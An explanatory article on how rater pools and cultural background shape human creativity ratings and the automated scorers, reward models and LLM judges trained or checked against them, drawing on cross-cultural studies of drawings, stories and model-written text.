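# Cultural and rater bias in automated scores of creativity and quality

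## How human ratings become automated scores

Automated creativity scoring uses software to assign a number to how creative a piece of work is, such as a list of ideas, a proposed solution or a short story. Researchers adopted it to save the cost of human raters. *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German* (Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues) traces the first attempts to the end of the 1960s, when a statistical model predicted human scores on the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking from features as simple as the number of words in an answer. Most programs in use now are language models. They score answers from schoolchildren and research volunteers, and text written by other language models.

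No instrument measures creativity directly, so an automated scorer counts as accurate when its scores match human ratings. The people whose ratings were used to build or check the scorer are its rater pool, and they may be students, teachers, experts or paid online workers. Their tastes and habits influence its scores, which can lead to cultural bias when the raters come from one culture and the people being scored come from another. Essay-scoring software and the systems that steer chatbot training depend on raters in the same way, but creativity is the clearest case because its standards are openly a matter of judgement. PISA, the international school test run by the OECD, included creative thinking in 2022. *AI-Powered Scoring for Creative Thinking* (Primi, Beaty and colleagues, 2026) reviews automated methods for that test and lists comparability across cultures among the problems still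 open.

### Three tasks

Two psychology students each have three minutes to think of as many original uses for a fork as possible. One suggests putting it in an anthill as a bridge for the ants, and the other suggests painting with it. An audio recorder captures their answers, and an experimenter later transcribes them.

Both ideas come from an experiment in Italian that Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*. The experiment used the Alternate Uses Task, the standard test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. Most research on automated creativity scoring has used this task, and its answers are short, often a few words.

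Creative problem solving requires more of the respondent (the person or language model that writes the answer), who reads about an everyday dilemma and proposes a solution. In an example from *The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024), a coworker's roommate is causing trouble at work, and both people may lose their jobs over it. The scenario is deliberately ambiguous and has no single correct solution, though a solution can still be bad.

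In the five-sentence story task, the respondent gets three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and writes a story that uses them all. Luchini, Moosa and colleagues collected such stories in eleven languages for *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives*. The stories in their main English set were about 71 words long, which is enough for style and plot, as well as the idea, to affect a rater's judgment.

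Psychologists usually call a response creative when it is both new and fitting. Many automated scorers predict only originality, which is how new or unusual raters judge the response to be. The ant bridge might score high on originality but low on usefulness.

### Experts left alone, students trained

The classic way to judge the originality of an idea like the ant bridge is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the social psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. According to *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011), she was reacting against the many creativity tests that claimed to be objective, even though their scoring rules often came from the test author's own intuition about what is creative. Amabile replaced the rules with a definition that counts a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers, working independently, agree that it is.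 Appropriate observers are people who know that kind of work.

Because of this definition, judges receive no training or criteria and may not confer. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them against one another rather than against the masterpieces of the field, beside which ordinary people's collages or poems would all look poor. When researchers apply the technique to a new task, the judges also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, beauty, so the researchers can check whether the creativity ratings merely reflect those qualities.

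Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe this as a theoretically neutral stance on criteria. But if creativity is defined as what suitable judges agree on, a suitable panel that agrees cannot be wrong, so the result depends on who counts as suitable. Hennessey and her co-authors accept this and write that all judgements of creativity are "necessarily relative and bounded by time and place". For work across cultures, they favour judges from the same background as the people who made the products.

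Experts are expensive, and critics complained that the technique gave raters too little guidance. In 2008 Paul Silvia and colleagues proposed a successor, the subjective scoring method, which uses trained non-experts. Raters score each idea from 1 to 5 based on how uncommon it is, how remote it is from everyday thinking, and how clever it is. Two university students rated the ant bridge this way. They did not know the purpose of the experiment or who or what had produced each idea, and they had trained until they agreed closely with expert raters.

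The successor reverses two of Amabile's rules by giving raters criteria and training. Hennessey and colleagues reasonably object that training judges to agree undermines the meaning of their agreement. High agreement among untrained judges is evidence that people who know the field see the same quality in the work, but trained judges may agree only because of their training. Laverghetta and colleagues use the old name, "Consensual Assessment Technique", for ratings by trained raters, so readers can't rely on the name alone to tell how a dataset was produced.

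Whichever method they use, researchers then combine the ratings of each response into one reference score, usually the plain average, and treat it as the correct score. If three raters give the ant bridge 5, 4 and 3, its reference score is 4, which doesn't show that they disagreed. Averaging is fair when every rater sees every response. Goecke and colleagues had too many responses for that, 18,653 from school pupils, so they divided them among 40 raters hired through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each rater scored about 1,569 responses. The researchers estimated that this would take two and a half hours, or less than six seconds per response. With plain averaging, pupils whose responses went to harsh raters would have received unfairly low scores, so the researchers took the reference scores from a statistical model that accounts for differences in how raters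 use the scale.

### Measures of agreement

Reliability is consistency: would another set of similar raters have produced much the same scores? Hennessey and colleagues give the formula that Amabile first used, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between pairs of them:

reliability = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose any two judges' ratings correlate only weakly (*r* = 0.30). The average of two judges' ratings then has a reliability of 0.46, and the average of ten has 0.81, above the 0.70 that researchers usually accept. A large panel can therefore produce a reliable average even though its members often disagree.

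Validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure, which is separate from whether it is consistent. A program that scored stories by counting words would be perfectly consistent, but it would not be measuring originality. Its scores would still look somewhat valid, because in the stories that Luchini and colleagues collected, word count alone correlated with human originality ratings at between 0.26 and 0.63, depending on the language.

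Those figures are Pearson correlations, the most common way to compare an automated scorer with human raters. Pearson's *r* runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It doesn't measure whether one set is higher overall. If one rater gives three ideas 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the second rater scored every idea two points higher.

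The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can detect this if the researcher picks the right version. A version that measures consistency would also give those two raters a 1. The version for absolute agreement gives 0.33 for a single rater's scores and 0.50 for the average of the two. *Updated guidelines on selecting an ICC for interrater reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2022) includes a flowchart for choosing a version, and readers need to know which one a report used. Even the right version can make ratings look better than they are. The two raters who scored the fork ideas reached an ICC of 0.93, but 94% of all their scores were 2, so they mostly agreed that nearly all the ideas were equally unoriginal.

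The OECD sensibly used more than one test of agreement between judges when it had researchers rescore a sample of PISA answers. The rules in the OECD's *Creative minds in action* required two judges' scores to correlate above 0.75, differ by less than one point on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and stay within a limit on large disagreements before one of the judges scored the remaining answers alone.

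### From ratings to a program

Semantic distance, the older automated method, produces a score without human ratings. It uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another, and treats an idea as original when it lies far from the object in the question. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two. In an example from Domanti and colleagues, someone uses a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the distance is 0.63. For single responses, the scores match human ratings only modestly, and a nonsensical answer can score high. The *Semantic Scoring* page of Open Scoring, a service that offers the method, now recommends a scorer built on a language model for most purposes.

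That newer kind is a scoring model: a model trained on human ratings to predict the score that raters would give a new response. Luchini and colleagues began with RoBERTa, a language model with about 123 million adjustable numbers that had already processed a vast amount of English text. They replaced its usual output with a layer that produces a single number. Then they split 997 rated stories into parts. The model trained on 598 of them. For each one it produced a score, the training program computed the squared difference from the reference score, and it adjusted the model to make that difference smaller:

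error = average of (predicted score − reference score)²

If the reference score is 4 and the model outputs 2.5, the squared error is 2.25. The researchers ran the model through the training stories 25 times, used 83 other stories to choose settings such as the size of each adjustment, and kept the rest for testing. The test stories included 144 written to three prompt words not used in training. Other models, which score alternate uses, were trained on far more data. OCSAI was trained on 27,217 rated responses, and CLAUS on 136,621 in twelve languages.

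The error formula compares a model's scores only with the reference scores and includes no separate measure of creativity. A model with zero error would therefore reproduce its raters' scores exactly, including the effects of any dislike they had of dialect, slang or unfamiliar customs.

A reward model learns from choices between two responses. It is a scoring model too, but its training data are human preferences, and developers usually build one to steer the training of a language model. The mathematics is older than the technology. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes teachers who see two pieces of writing and pick the better one; researchers then fit a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns many such choices into one score per piece. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of two responses, then

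P(A beats B) = exp(*s*(A)) / (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of beating the other. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. In a reward model, a language model computes *s* from the text, so it can score responses that no rater has seen. For each pair, training lowers −log P(chosen response beats rejected response), which raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's.

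The formula uses only the differences between scores. A harsh rater who would mark every response a point lower still picks the same winner, so general harshness has no effect. Differences in taste do affect the scores. Suppose 80 raters come from a group whose members prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and 20 come from a group whose members prefer A 20% of the time. Overall, A wins 60% of the choices and the model scores it higher. If the group sizes were reversed, A would win 30% and the model would score B higher, even though each group's preferences were the same.

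An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare responses, with no special training for the task. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) prompts the model to act as an expert judge and give five proposed uses for an object a single score from 1 to 5, based on whether they are original, varied and physically possible. Under the prompt's criteria, five distinct and highly original uses earn a 5, and valid but mostly conventional uses earn a 3. Domanti and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT-4o the same instructions as their two human raters and asked for a number between 10 and 50. An LLM judge's standards come from its prompt and from whatever text and human feedback shaped the model, so no one can list the raters behind its scores. Researchers use human ratings only afterwards, to check the judge.

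For the fork ideas, the half of the students that each scorer ranked as more creative averaged 2.11 from the human raters, 2.70 from OCSAI, 3.09 from CLAUS and 3.07 from ChatGPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Part of the gap is because CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o scored on other scales and the researchers converted the results. Even so, a pass mark of 3 would produce very different lists of creative students depending on the scorer.

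### Four populations

At least four groups of people are involved in a score: the raters, the respondents, the question writers, and the people the scores affect. People discussing bias often refer to "the data" as if it came from a single group.

Goecke and colleagues told 1,272 pupils in grades 5 to 12 that a classroom had become 4°C warmer over 19 years and asked for as many reasons as they could give. Science educators wrote the question, and online workers with sufficient German rated the answers. One answer that counted as highly creative had a supernatural person from another dimension making the sun hotter. Automated scores may also be used on a different group of people, since the researchers mention personnel selection as a possible application. A scorer could accurately reproduce the online workers' opinions of pupils' answers and still be a poor guide to adult job applicants.

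A mismatch can arise at any of these points. Luchini and colleagues chose their prompt carefully. Co-authors who spoke the eleven languages reviewed the available prompts and picked "pen, paper, write" as the most accessible across languages and cultures. They also recruited separate raters for each language, so that fluent speakers judged every story in the original. This is fair to the writers but makes scores hard to compare across languages. Suppose Polish stories averaged 3.2 and Arabic ones 2.8. The stories might differ, or the Arabic raters might be harsher, and good agreement within each team would not show which.

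### Error, severity and standards

Suppose one group of raters gives the ant bridge a 4 and painting with a fork a 2. A second group might rate them differently for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Rater error is accidental, as when a tired or hurried rater gives a 2 to an idea they would have given a 4 an hour earlier. These errors can make scores too high or too low, so averaging ratings from more people reduces their effect.

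Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than other raters. A group that gives the two ideas 3 and 1 has the same opinion of them as the first group but uses the scale more strictly. Adding a point to each of their scores removes the gap, but adding more raters from that group does not. A single constant cannot correct severity that varies with whose work is being rated. This pattern is called differential rater functioning, and the editorial *Rater effects* describes it as raters becoming harsh or lenient with particular subgroups of examinees.

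If the second group consistently gives the ant bridge a 2 and the painting a 4, the two groups have different standards. The second group may think a creative use should be one a person could actually want. That isn't a mistake, and more ratings would show the same preference. *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment* describes a similar contrast between Western traditions, which often prize originality and individual agency, and many East Asian traditions, which put more weight on appropriateness. This is a broad difference in emphasis. The OECD's *Seven Questions About Creativity and Creative Thinking* reports on the PISA rescoring project, which drew on more than 100 judges in 16 combinations of country and language. It found cultural differences in judgement, but judges everywhere gave strong importance to appropriateness, originality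 and value.

A scoring model learns from reference scores that already merge error, severity and standards into one number, so it cannot separate them. Laverghetta and colleagues (2024) describe a program in which language models write creative problem-solving questions, other language models answer them, and a scoring model picks out the questions that drew the most original answers. The researchers checked whether the scoring model simply favoured longer answers. They also acknowledged that its training data had been "curated using raters from a Western background", which made bias "even more likely", and called for originality ratings that represent a wider range of cultures. Another comparison with the original raters could not have shown whether the model was culturally biased, because any standard those raters shared would have counted as correct.

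## How much raters' cultural background changes the scores they give

An automated scorer reproduces whatever tendencies its raters share, so it matters how much people from different cultures disagree about the same work. Psychologists have tested this most directly by having judges in two countries score the same set of works. They have done this several times, mostly with drawings, and the results are fairly consistent. Judges in different countries rank the works in much the same order, but one country's judges often give higher scores overall. Nearly all of these judges were university students scoring pictures, and there is far less evidence about the written ideas and stories that automated scorers usually handle.

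### The same work, judged in two countries

In *Cultural Influences on Artistic Creativity and Its Evaluation* (Niu and Sternberg, 2001), American and Chinese students made collages and drew aliens, and judges from both countries rated all of the work. Both groups of judges rated the American work as more creative. They used similar criteria and differed mainly in that the American judges were stricter. This is evidence against the simplest form of cultural bias, in which judges prefer work from their own country.

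Chen, Kasof and colleagues (2002), in *Creativity in Drawings of Geometric Shapes*, measured how closely Chinese and European American judges agree on creativity. Students in the United States and China drew pictures titled "Triangle", "Rectangle" and "Circle". Eight Chinese and six European American undergraduates judged 294 of these drawings, made by 50 European American and 48 Chinese students. They rated creativity from 1 to 5, following the Consensual Assessment Technique. The two panels' average scores correlated at between 0.93 and 0.95 for each shape, and at 0.97 for the three shapes together. Both panels gave high scores to drawings that reinterpreted the title, such as a circle of friends, and low scores to plain shapes. Neither panel's creativity scores differed significantly between the two countries' drawings.

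The task probably made it easier for judges from different cultures to agree. Some students drew a bare triangle and others drew the Egyptian pyramids, and judges don't need to share a culture to see which is more imaginative. Individual judges also agreed unusually well. Solving the reliability formula for the correlation between two judges gives an average of about 0.80 for the American judges' triangle scores.

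Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy (2021) used much larger panels in *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*. They took 100 drawings of alien creatures, half by students in Russia and half by students in the United Arab Emirates, and erased any writing on them. In each country, 53 other students rated every drawing from 1 to 5. The two panels' averages correlated at 0.89, but the Russian judges scored the drawings 0.48 points higher.

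| | Russian judges | Emirati judges |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings from Russia | 3.12 | 2.54 |
| Drawings from the Emirates | 2.33 | 1.94 |

That gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the drawings' scores were spread. It would matter a great deal for any fixed cut-off. With a pass mark of 3, the Russian judges would pass the average Russian drawing and the Emirati judges would fail it, although the two panels largely agree on which drawings are best.

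The same averages give a rough estimate of favouritism. Russian judges scored the Russian drawings 0.79 higher than the Emirati ones, and Emirati judges scored them 0.60 higher. If each panel had favoured its own side, the Russian lead would be larger among the Russian judges. It is, but only by 0.19, which is much smaller than the lead either panel gave the Russian drawings.

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural and Bilingual Influences on Artistic Creativity Performances*, compared three panels of seven students each: Germans, Chinese students at universities in Berlin, and students in China. The judges scored collages and alien drawings by 106 students on a scale from 1 to 7. The average creativity score was 4.09 from the German panel, 4.89 from the Chinese panel in Berlin and 4.73 from the panel in China. The researchers found no significant tendency to favour work from the judges'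 own culture. For the alien drawings, the panel in China scored work by German students without Asian parents 0.42 higher than work by students in China, while the German panel scored it 0.28 higher. For the collages, the gap was larger in the German panel's scores.

If living in Germany had made the Berlin panel judge more like Germans, its scores should have fallen between those of the other two panels, but they were the furthest from the German scores. With only seven people in a panel, a few generous judges could have caused this. The significance tests can't rule this out because they don't treat the judges as a sample from a wider population. They show that these seven Germans were stricter than these fourteen Chinese students, not that Germans in general are stricter. Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy's tests have the same weakness, though a fluke is less likely with 53 judges in each panel.

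Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy describe the closest evidence for written ideas, a comparison of German and Chinese people's solutions to creative problems from working life. Judges from both countries rated the German solutions higher on most measures, a pattern similar to the one for drawings.

In most of these comparisons, the judges weren't told who had made the work, which may be one reason they showed so little favouritism. Chen and colleagues cite a series of older experiments in which researchers changed only the group the work's maker seemed to belong to, and judges favoured their own group. Hiding names and nationalities from raters is therefore worthwhile, though it won't help much if the writing reveals where its author comes from.

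### What people say creativity is

Instead of studying scores, other researchers ask people what they think creativity is. Psychologists call these everyday ideas implicit theories. The usual claim is that Western cultures prize a break with the past, while East Asian cultures also value reworking a tradition well. Niu and Sternberg (2006), in *The Philosophical Roots of Western and Eastern Conceptions of Creativity*, trace the contrast to old ideas of divine inspiration in the West and of nature's own creativity in ancient Chinese thought. A standard example is Chinese brush painting, where people may admire a painter for an authentic version of a very old subject.

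Experiments support this contrast less well than one might expect. In *Implicit Theories of Creativity Across Cultures*, Paletz and Peng (2008) asked students in Japan, China and the United States to judge products that varied in novelty and appropriateness. Novelty mattered in all three countries. Appropriateness made less difference to the Chinese students than to the Americans or the Japanese, which is evidence against a single East Asian view of creativity. In *Implicit Theories of Creative Ideas*, Loewenstein and Mueller (2016) found that Chinese participants accepted a broader range of cues as signs of creativity than Americans did. Both results suggest that American and Chinese raters might disagree about some ideas, but neither supports the generalization that Chinese raters care more about appropriateness.

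Ideas about creativity also depend on the field. Tang, Baer and Kaufman (2014), in *Implicit Theories of Creativity in Computer Science*, asked 308 Chinese computer scientists for adjectives describing a creative member of their profession. Then 1,069 people in China and 971 in the United States, including both computer scientists and people outside the field, rated how well each adjective fitted. The answers formed four clusters: smart and effective, outgoing, creative in thinking, and unsociable. Because all the adjectives came from China, the list may have missed traits that only Americans associate with creative computer scientists.

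A bigger problem for building a scorer is that these respondents described a person rather than a piece of work. Someone who pictures creative programmers as unsociable could still score a particular program exactly as everyone else does. Even beliefs about creative products may not carry over into scores. Chen and colleagues found that creativity and liking correlated at 0.95 in both of their panels, although writers on culture often say that collectivist societies value conformity over creativity, which suggests that Chinese judges might recognise a creative drawing without much liking it. Surveys of lay ideas can suggest where raters might disagree, but finding out whether they do requires ratings of actual work.

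### Four routes from culture to score

Comparing the average scores of panels from two countries can't show why they differ. If one panel scores a story half a point lower than the other, its members might care less about novelty, have heard the idea before, use the scale more strictly, or have missed a joke.

The weight that raters give to novelty and fit is the explanation that researchers discuss most. As a simple model, let *w* be the share of the judgement that depends on novelty:

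creativity = *w* × novelty + (1 − *w*) × fit

Suppose all raters give the ant bridge from the fork task 5 for novelty and 2 for fit, and painting with a fork 3 and 4. A rater with *w* = 0.7 then scores the ant bridge 4.1 overall and the painting 3.3. A rater with *w* = 0.3 scores them 2.9 and 3.7, which reverses their order even though the two raters agree on each idea's novelty and fit.

Researchers can isolate this route by varying novelty and fit independently and measuring how much each one moves the ratings in each country, as Paletz and Peng did. It's easier to have judges rate novelty, fit and creativity separately and then compare the relationships between them. Yi and colleagues had all their judges rate appropriateness as well as creativity. The two ratings were unrelated (*r* = −0.02) for the collages, which were meant to express an emotion, but correlated at 0.69 for the aliens.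 These figures combine all the artworks and don't compare countries, but they suggest that fit matters much more for some tasks than for others, so a difference between countries on one task may not hold for another.

Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy suspected that the Emirati judges placed less value on breaking with convention. To test this, they counted how far each alien departed from the standard features of animals on Earth: symmetry, two eyes and four limbs. Aliens that broke these rules more often got slightly higher scores from both panels, with a correlation of 0.26 for the Russians and 0.18 for the Emiratis. Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy treat the difference as support for their explanation because only the Russian correlation was statistically significant. But both correlations are weak and close together, so they provide very little evidence about whether the panels valued rule-breaking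 differently.

Culture can also affect scores through what's common or rare where the rater lives. An idea seems original partly because few people have it, and how many people have it varies from place to place. Chen and colleagues mention research on children's stories about an animal's adventures, in which Chinese children were more likely than Canadian children to choose dragons and pandas, and less likely to choose unicorns and cougars. A teacher in Beijing who has read fifty dragon stories may give the next one a lower score than a teacher in Toronto would, even if both care equally about novelty. Familiarity with a style can have the opposite effect. Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy describe an experiment by Bao and colleagues (2016) in which Chinese viewers preferred traditional Chinese paintings and Western viewers preferred Western ones. Those viewers were rating their preferences, though,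 and familiarity may make a painting more appealing but also make it seem less original.

A researcher could test for this by counting how often people in each country produce each idea, then checking whether raters give lower scores to ideas that are common in their own country. Raters who grew up in the same country but now live in different places would make a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues chose geometric shapes partly because the shapes should be about equally familiar in both countries. That choice was sensible for their purposes, but it also removed a likely source of disagreement.

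Panels can also agree about the work but use the scale differently. The clearest test is to have the same raters both score the works and choose between pairs of them. General harshness doesn't affect choices between pairs, so a gap between panels that appears in the scores but not in the choices comes from how they use the scale. The three drawing studies with published panel averages collected only ratings. But the judges in two of them rated several qualities, which gives a clue, because a panel that just tended to give high scores would do so for every quality.

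In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Chinese judges scored the drawings about 0.25 points higher than American judges did for creativity, but about 0.21 points lower for how much they liked them, averaged over the four groups of drawings. The researchers describe the Chinese judges as more positive on all four qualities, because a line predicting Chinese scores from American ones started above zero each time. The line can also start above zero when one panel uses a narrower range of scores, so this doesn't show that the panel's average was higher. The researchers suggest that Chinese judges, being more modest, may see other people's work as better than their own, but modesty doesn't easily explain why they liked the drawings less.

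The gap between panels in Yi and colleagues' experiment was also uneven. German judges scored creativity 0.64 points lower than the judges in China did, but appropriateness only 0.18 points lower. Adding one fixed amount to every German score would therefore be wrong for at least one of these qualities. Estimating the judges' severity separately for each question and task would be safer.

The remaining way cultural background can affect scores is through raters' knowledge of the language and its references. A rater who doesn't recognise a proverb may credit the writer with inventing it and give a higher score, while one who misses a pun may think the sentence is nonsense and give a lower one. An experiment could isolate this effect by giving half of the raters in one country a short note explaining the reference and comparing their scores with those of the other half. Another could have one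 group of bilingual raters score a story in the original and a similar group score a translation, though translation also changes the style.

Cross-cultural researchers like drawings because they avoid most of this problem. Raters don't need to know an idiom to appreciate a drawing of an alien. A short story may depend on irony, dialect and an allusion to a television programme, and two panels could disagree about all three. The correlations of 0.89 and 0.97 for drawings are therefore probably higher than we should expect for stories.

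### Individual taste and expertise

A large panel's average score can be reliable even when its members often disagree. A high correlation between two national panels therefore shows only that their average tastes are alike, and is little evidence of how closely any two raters would agree.

Even judges from the same country can disagree widely, as the collage scores show. The seven German judges' average creativity score for the collages had a reliability of 0.61, which implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between any two judges. One German student's score for a collage would therefore barely help predict another's. The same calculation for the aliens gives a correlation of 0.39. A dataset with two or three raters per response could easily reflect those raters' personal tastes more than their nationality.

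Raters' expertise can affect scores even more than their cultural background. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 10 experts and 106 students score 205 short poems. The two groups' average scores correlated at just 0.22, compared with 0.97 for Chinese and American students who judged drawings of simple shapes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because poems are harder to judge and the poetry experiment involved only one country. But if a researcher compares poets in one country with students in another, most of the disagreement may have nothing to do with culture.

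Raters' personal traits can also produce a gap in scores that looks cultural. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) asked 255 online raters to score 1,000 drawings by artists, other people and an image-generating model. The raters first filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they respond to art. Those who scored high on it rated the drawings as more creative overall, but the higher- and lower-scoring halves ranked the four sources of drawings in largely the same way.

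The Russian and Emirati panels differed in the same way: one gave higher scores, but their rankings were similar. Rondini and colleagues didn't compare nationalities, so their experiment can't show whether nationality or interest in art affects scores more. It does show that two panels from the same country could differ in severity just because one included more art lovers. To rule this out, a cross-cultural study would need to match its panels on interest in art, or at least measure it.

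### Ratings of text from language models

Research on language models has only recently begun to include such comparisons, and its designs are weaker than those of the studies of drawings. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, hired raters in India and Nigeria in case culture affected how people read stories. Each rater saw three short stories written to the same prompt, by people or by language models, and decided which of two was closer to the third in its themes, events and outcome. One rater in each country judged each of the 100 sets of stories, and the two agreed on 86% of the sets, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to 76% for sets in which three different models had written the stories.

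The 86% agreement between countries is encouraging, but the raters were judging similarity, which leaves less room for taste than judging quality does. Each set also had only one rater per country, so the study can't show how often two Indian raters would have agreed with each other. If they had also agreed 86% of the time, country would have made no difference, but if they had agreed 95% of the time, country would account for most of the disagreement.

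In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, who picked the better of two possible actions in everyday dilemmas written by a language model. In dilemmas about empathy, raters from the United States, England and all other countries chose the more empathetic action equally often, 42% of the time. The largest national gap for any of the four traits was four percentage points. Age made slightly more difference. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

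Equal averages can hide disagreement, because raters in two countries could both choose the empathetic action in 42% of dilemmas but choose it in different ones. The group of "other" nationalities also combines every country outside the United States and England, and it supplied only about 7% of the ratings. The raters were choosing what a person should do, so their answers don't show how they would rate the quality of a model's writing. Some large preference datasets are more relevant because they include raters from many countries who judge chatbot replies, but those raters often see different conversations. A stronger test would have several raters in each of two countries score the same model-written stories for originality and quality.

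### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Almost all of this research uses nationality to represent culture because it's easy to record, but the panels are much narrower than their labels suggest. The "American" panel in Chen and colleagues' experiment was six European American social science students. The researchers had tested 248 people in the United States, including 96 Asian Americans, the largest group. They kept only the 74 European Americans so that ethnicity wouldn't complicate the comparison with China, which made the result less informative about Americans. The Emirati judges were students at the American University of Sharjah who did the task in English. A panel of older people working in Arabic might have scored the aliens quite differently.

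University students in different countries may also be more alike than the general populations of those countries, because they are young and educated and many follow the same international films, games and websites. If so, these experiments underestimate how much the populations would disagree. The experiments may also overestimate the effect of culture, because countries differ in many other ways. *Creativity East and West* (Morris and Leung, 2010) argues that differences in wealth probably explain much of the gap between Western and East Asian countries in Nobel prizes, which people sometimes use to measure national creativity. Wealth, art teaching and experience with rating scales could affect judges too.

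Grouping countries into East and West doesn't help predict how strictly a panel will score. Chinese judges gave higher creativity scores than American and German judges, but Emirati judges gave lower scores than Russian ones. Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy treat the Emirates as closer to the East and Russia as closer to the West, and suggest that respect for established standards made the Emirati judges strict. Chen and colleagues suggest that East Asian modesty made the Chinese judges generous. Either explanation could be true, but both use "Eastern" culture to explain the scores after the fact, and neither team measured the trait it proposed.

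The difficulty of classifying people by culture is clearest for those with ties to two cultures. Yi and colleagues included work by 16 German students of Asian descent, most of whom spoke their parents' language at home. Their work averaged 4.35 across all the qualities the judges rated, almost the same as the 4.37 for other German students, while work by Chinese students who had moved to Germany averaged 4.11. These figures describe the people who made the art, not the raters, and the group was small. Even so, they suggest that where someone grew up and went to school may matter more than ancestry. Recording only ethnicity would have put the Asian Germans in the wrong group, and recording only country of residence would have misplaced the Chinese students in Berlin.

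Some researchers have started to look beyond nationality. Paletz, Peng and Li (2011), in *In the World or in the Head*, surveyed Asian Americans as a separate group in a study of whether people see creativity as inner reflection or as something expressed outwardly. Guo's (2021) doctoral dissertation on how well people judge the originality of ideas compared 341 American and 345 Chinese students and also measured their cultural orientation. After checking that the tests worked the same way for both groups, Guo found that the difference between the countries depended on the task.

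Anyone collecting ratings can easily do something similar by asking raters which languages they read well, where they went to school and how familiar they are with the kind of work they are scoring. If scores still differ between two countries when raters with similar answers are compared, something else about the countries is probably responsible. If the gap disappears, people building an automated scorer should recruit raters for those characteristics, since recruiting from more countries might not change the scores.

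## Choosing raters and combining their judgements

Even carefully recruited raters will disagree about what is creative. When researchers average the ratings, the larger group's taste counts for more. In an invented example, story A is very novel but hardly fits its prompt (novelty 5, fit 2), while story B is more ordinary but fits perfectly (novelty 3, fit 5). All the raters agree on those figures, but group 1 weights novelty at 0.8 and fit at 0.2, while group 2 weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. Group 1 therefore scores story A at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4.

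| Raters | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Group 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Nine from group 1 for every one from group 2 | 4.28 | 3.48 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 3.8 | 3.8 |

A scoring model trained on the nine-to-one pool would score story A as clearly more creative. One trained on the even pool would score the stories as equally creative, which no rater in either group believes. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would make either average more precise but wouldn't change it. Whoever builds the scorer has to choose those proportions, preferably before collecting any ratings.

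### Whose standard the score should express

The choice of raters depends on the purpose of the score. A publisher choosing stories for readers in India needs the judgements of Indian readers, whoever wrote the stories. A psychologist who wants to know how inventive Polish pupils seem to the people around them needs Polish raters. An international test has no single audience, so its builders must decide how much weight to give each group's judgements.

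The builders could average the ratings within each group and then average the groups, which gives every group equal influence regardless of how many raters it has. In the example, this produces a tie even from the nine-to-one pool. Weighting the groups by population would make the majority's preference win again. The builders could also keep a separate score for each group and train a model to predict all of the scores. They can't use a reliability statistic to choose between these options, because the options reflect different ideas of fairness.

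For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The researchers then repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. When all 100 were white, the winning model tended to suit the population as a whole better than the one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white people worse, a loss hidden by the population average. Even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when Americans rated it beside up to three others.

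Builders also have to choose between experts and ordinary people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The company's safety experts disagreed with the majority of the recruited raters on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority's was "safe". The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels reflect its policy better, while the majority's labels are a better guide to what users would think. Builders face the same choice with poems, where the scores of experts and students hardly correlate.

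### Recruiting the raters

Online platforms make it easy to find raters in many countries, but the people on them aren't typical of those countries. Kirk's team used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people, born in 75 countries. In Britain and the United States, Prolific could provide samples of 300 matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere the team ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that a few countries with many active workers wouldn't fill the places. All participants worked in English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Requiring English is a particular problem for research on culture because it excludes many of the people whose standards are likely to differ most.

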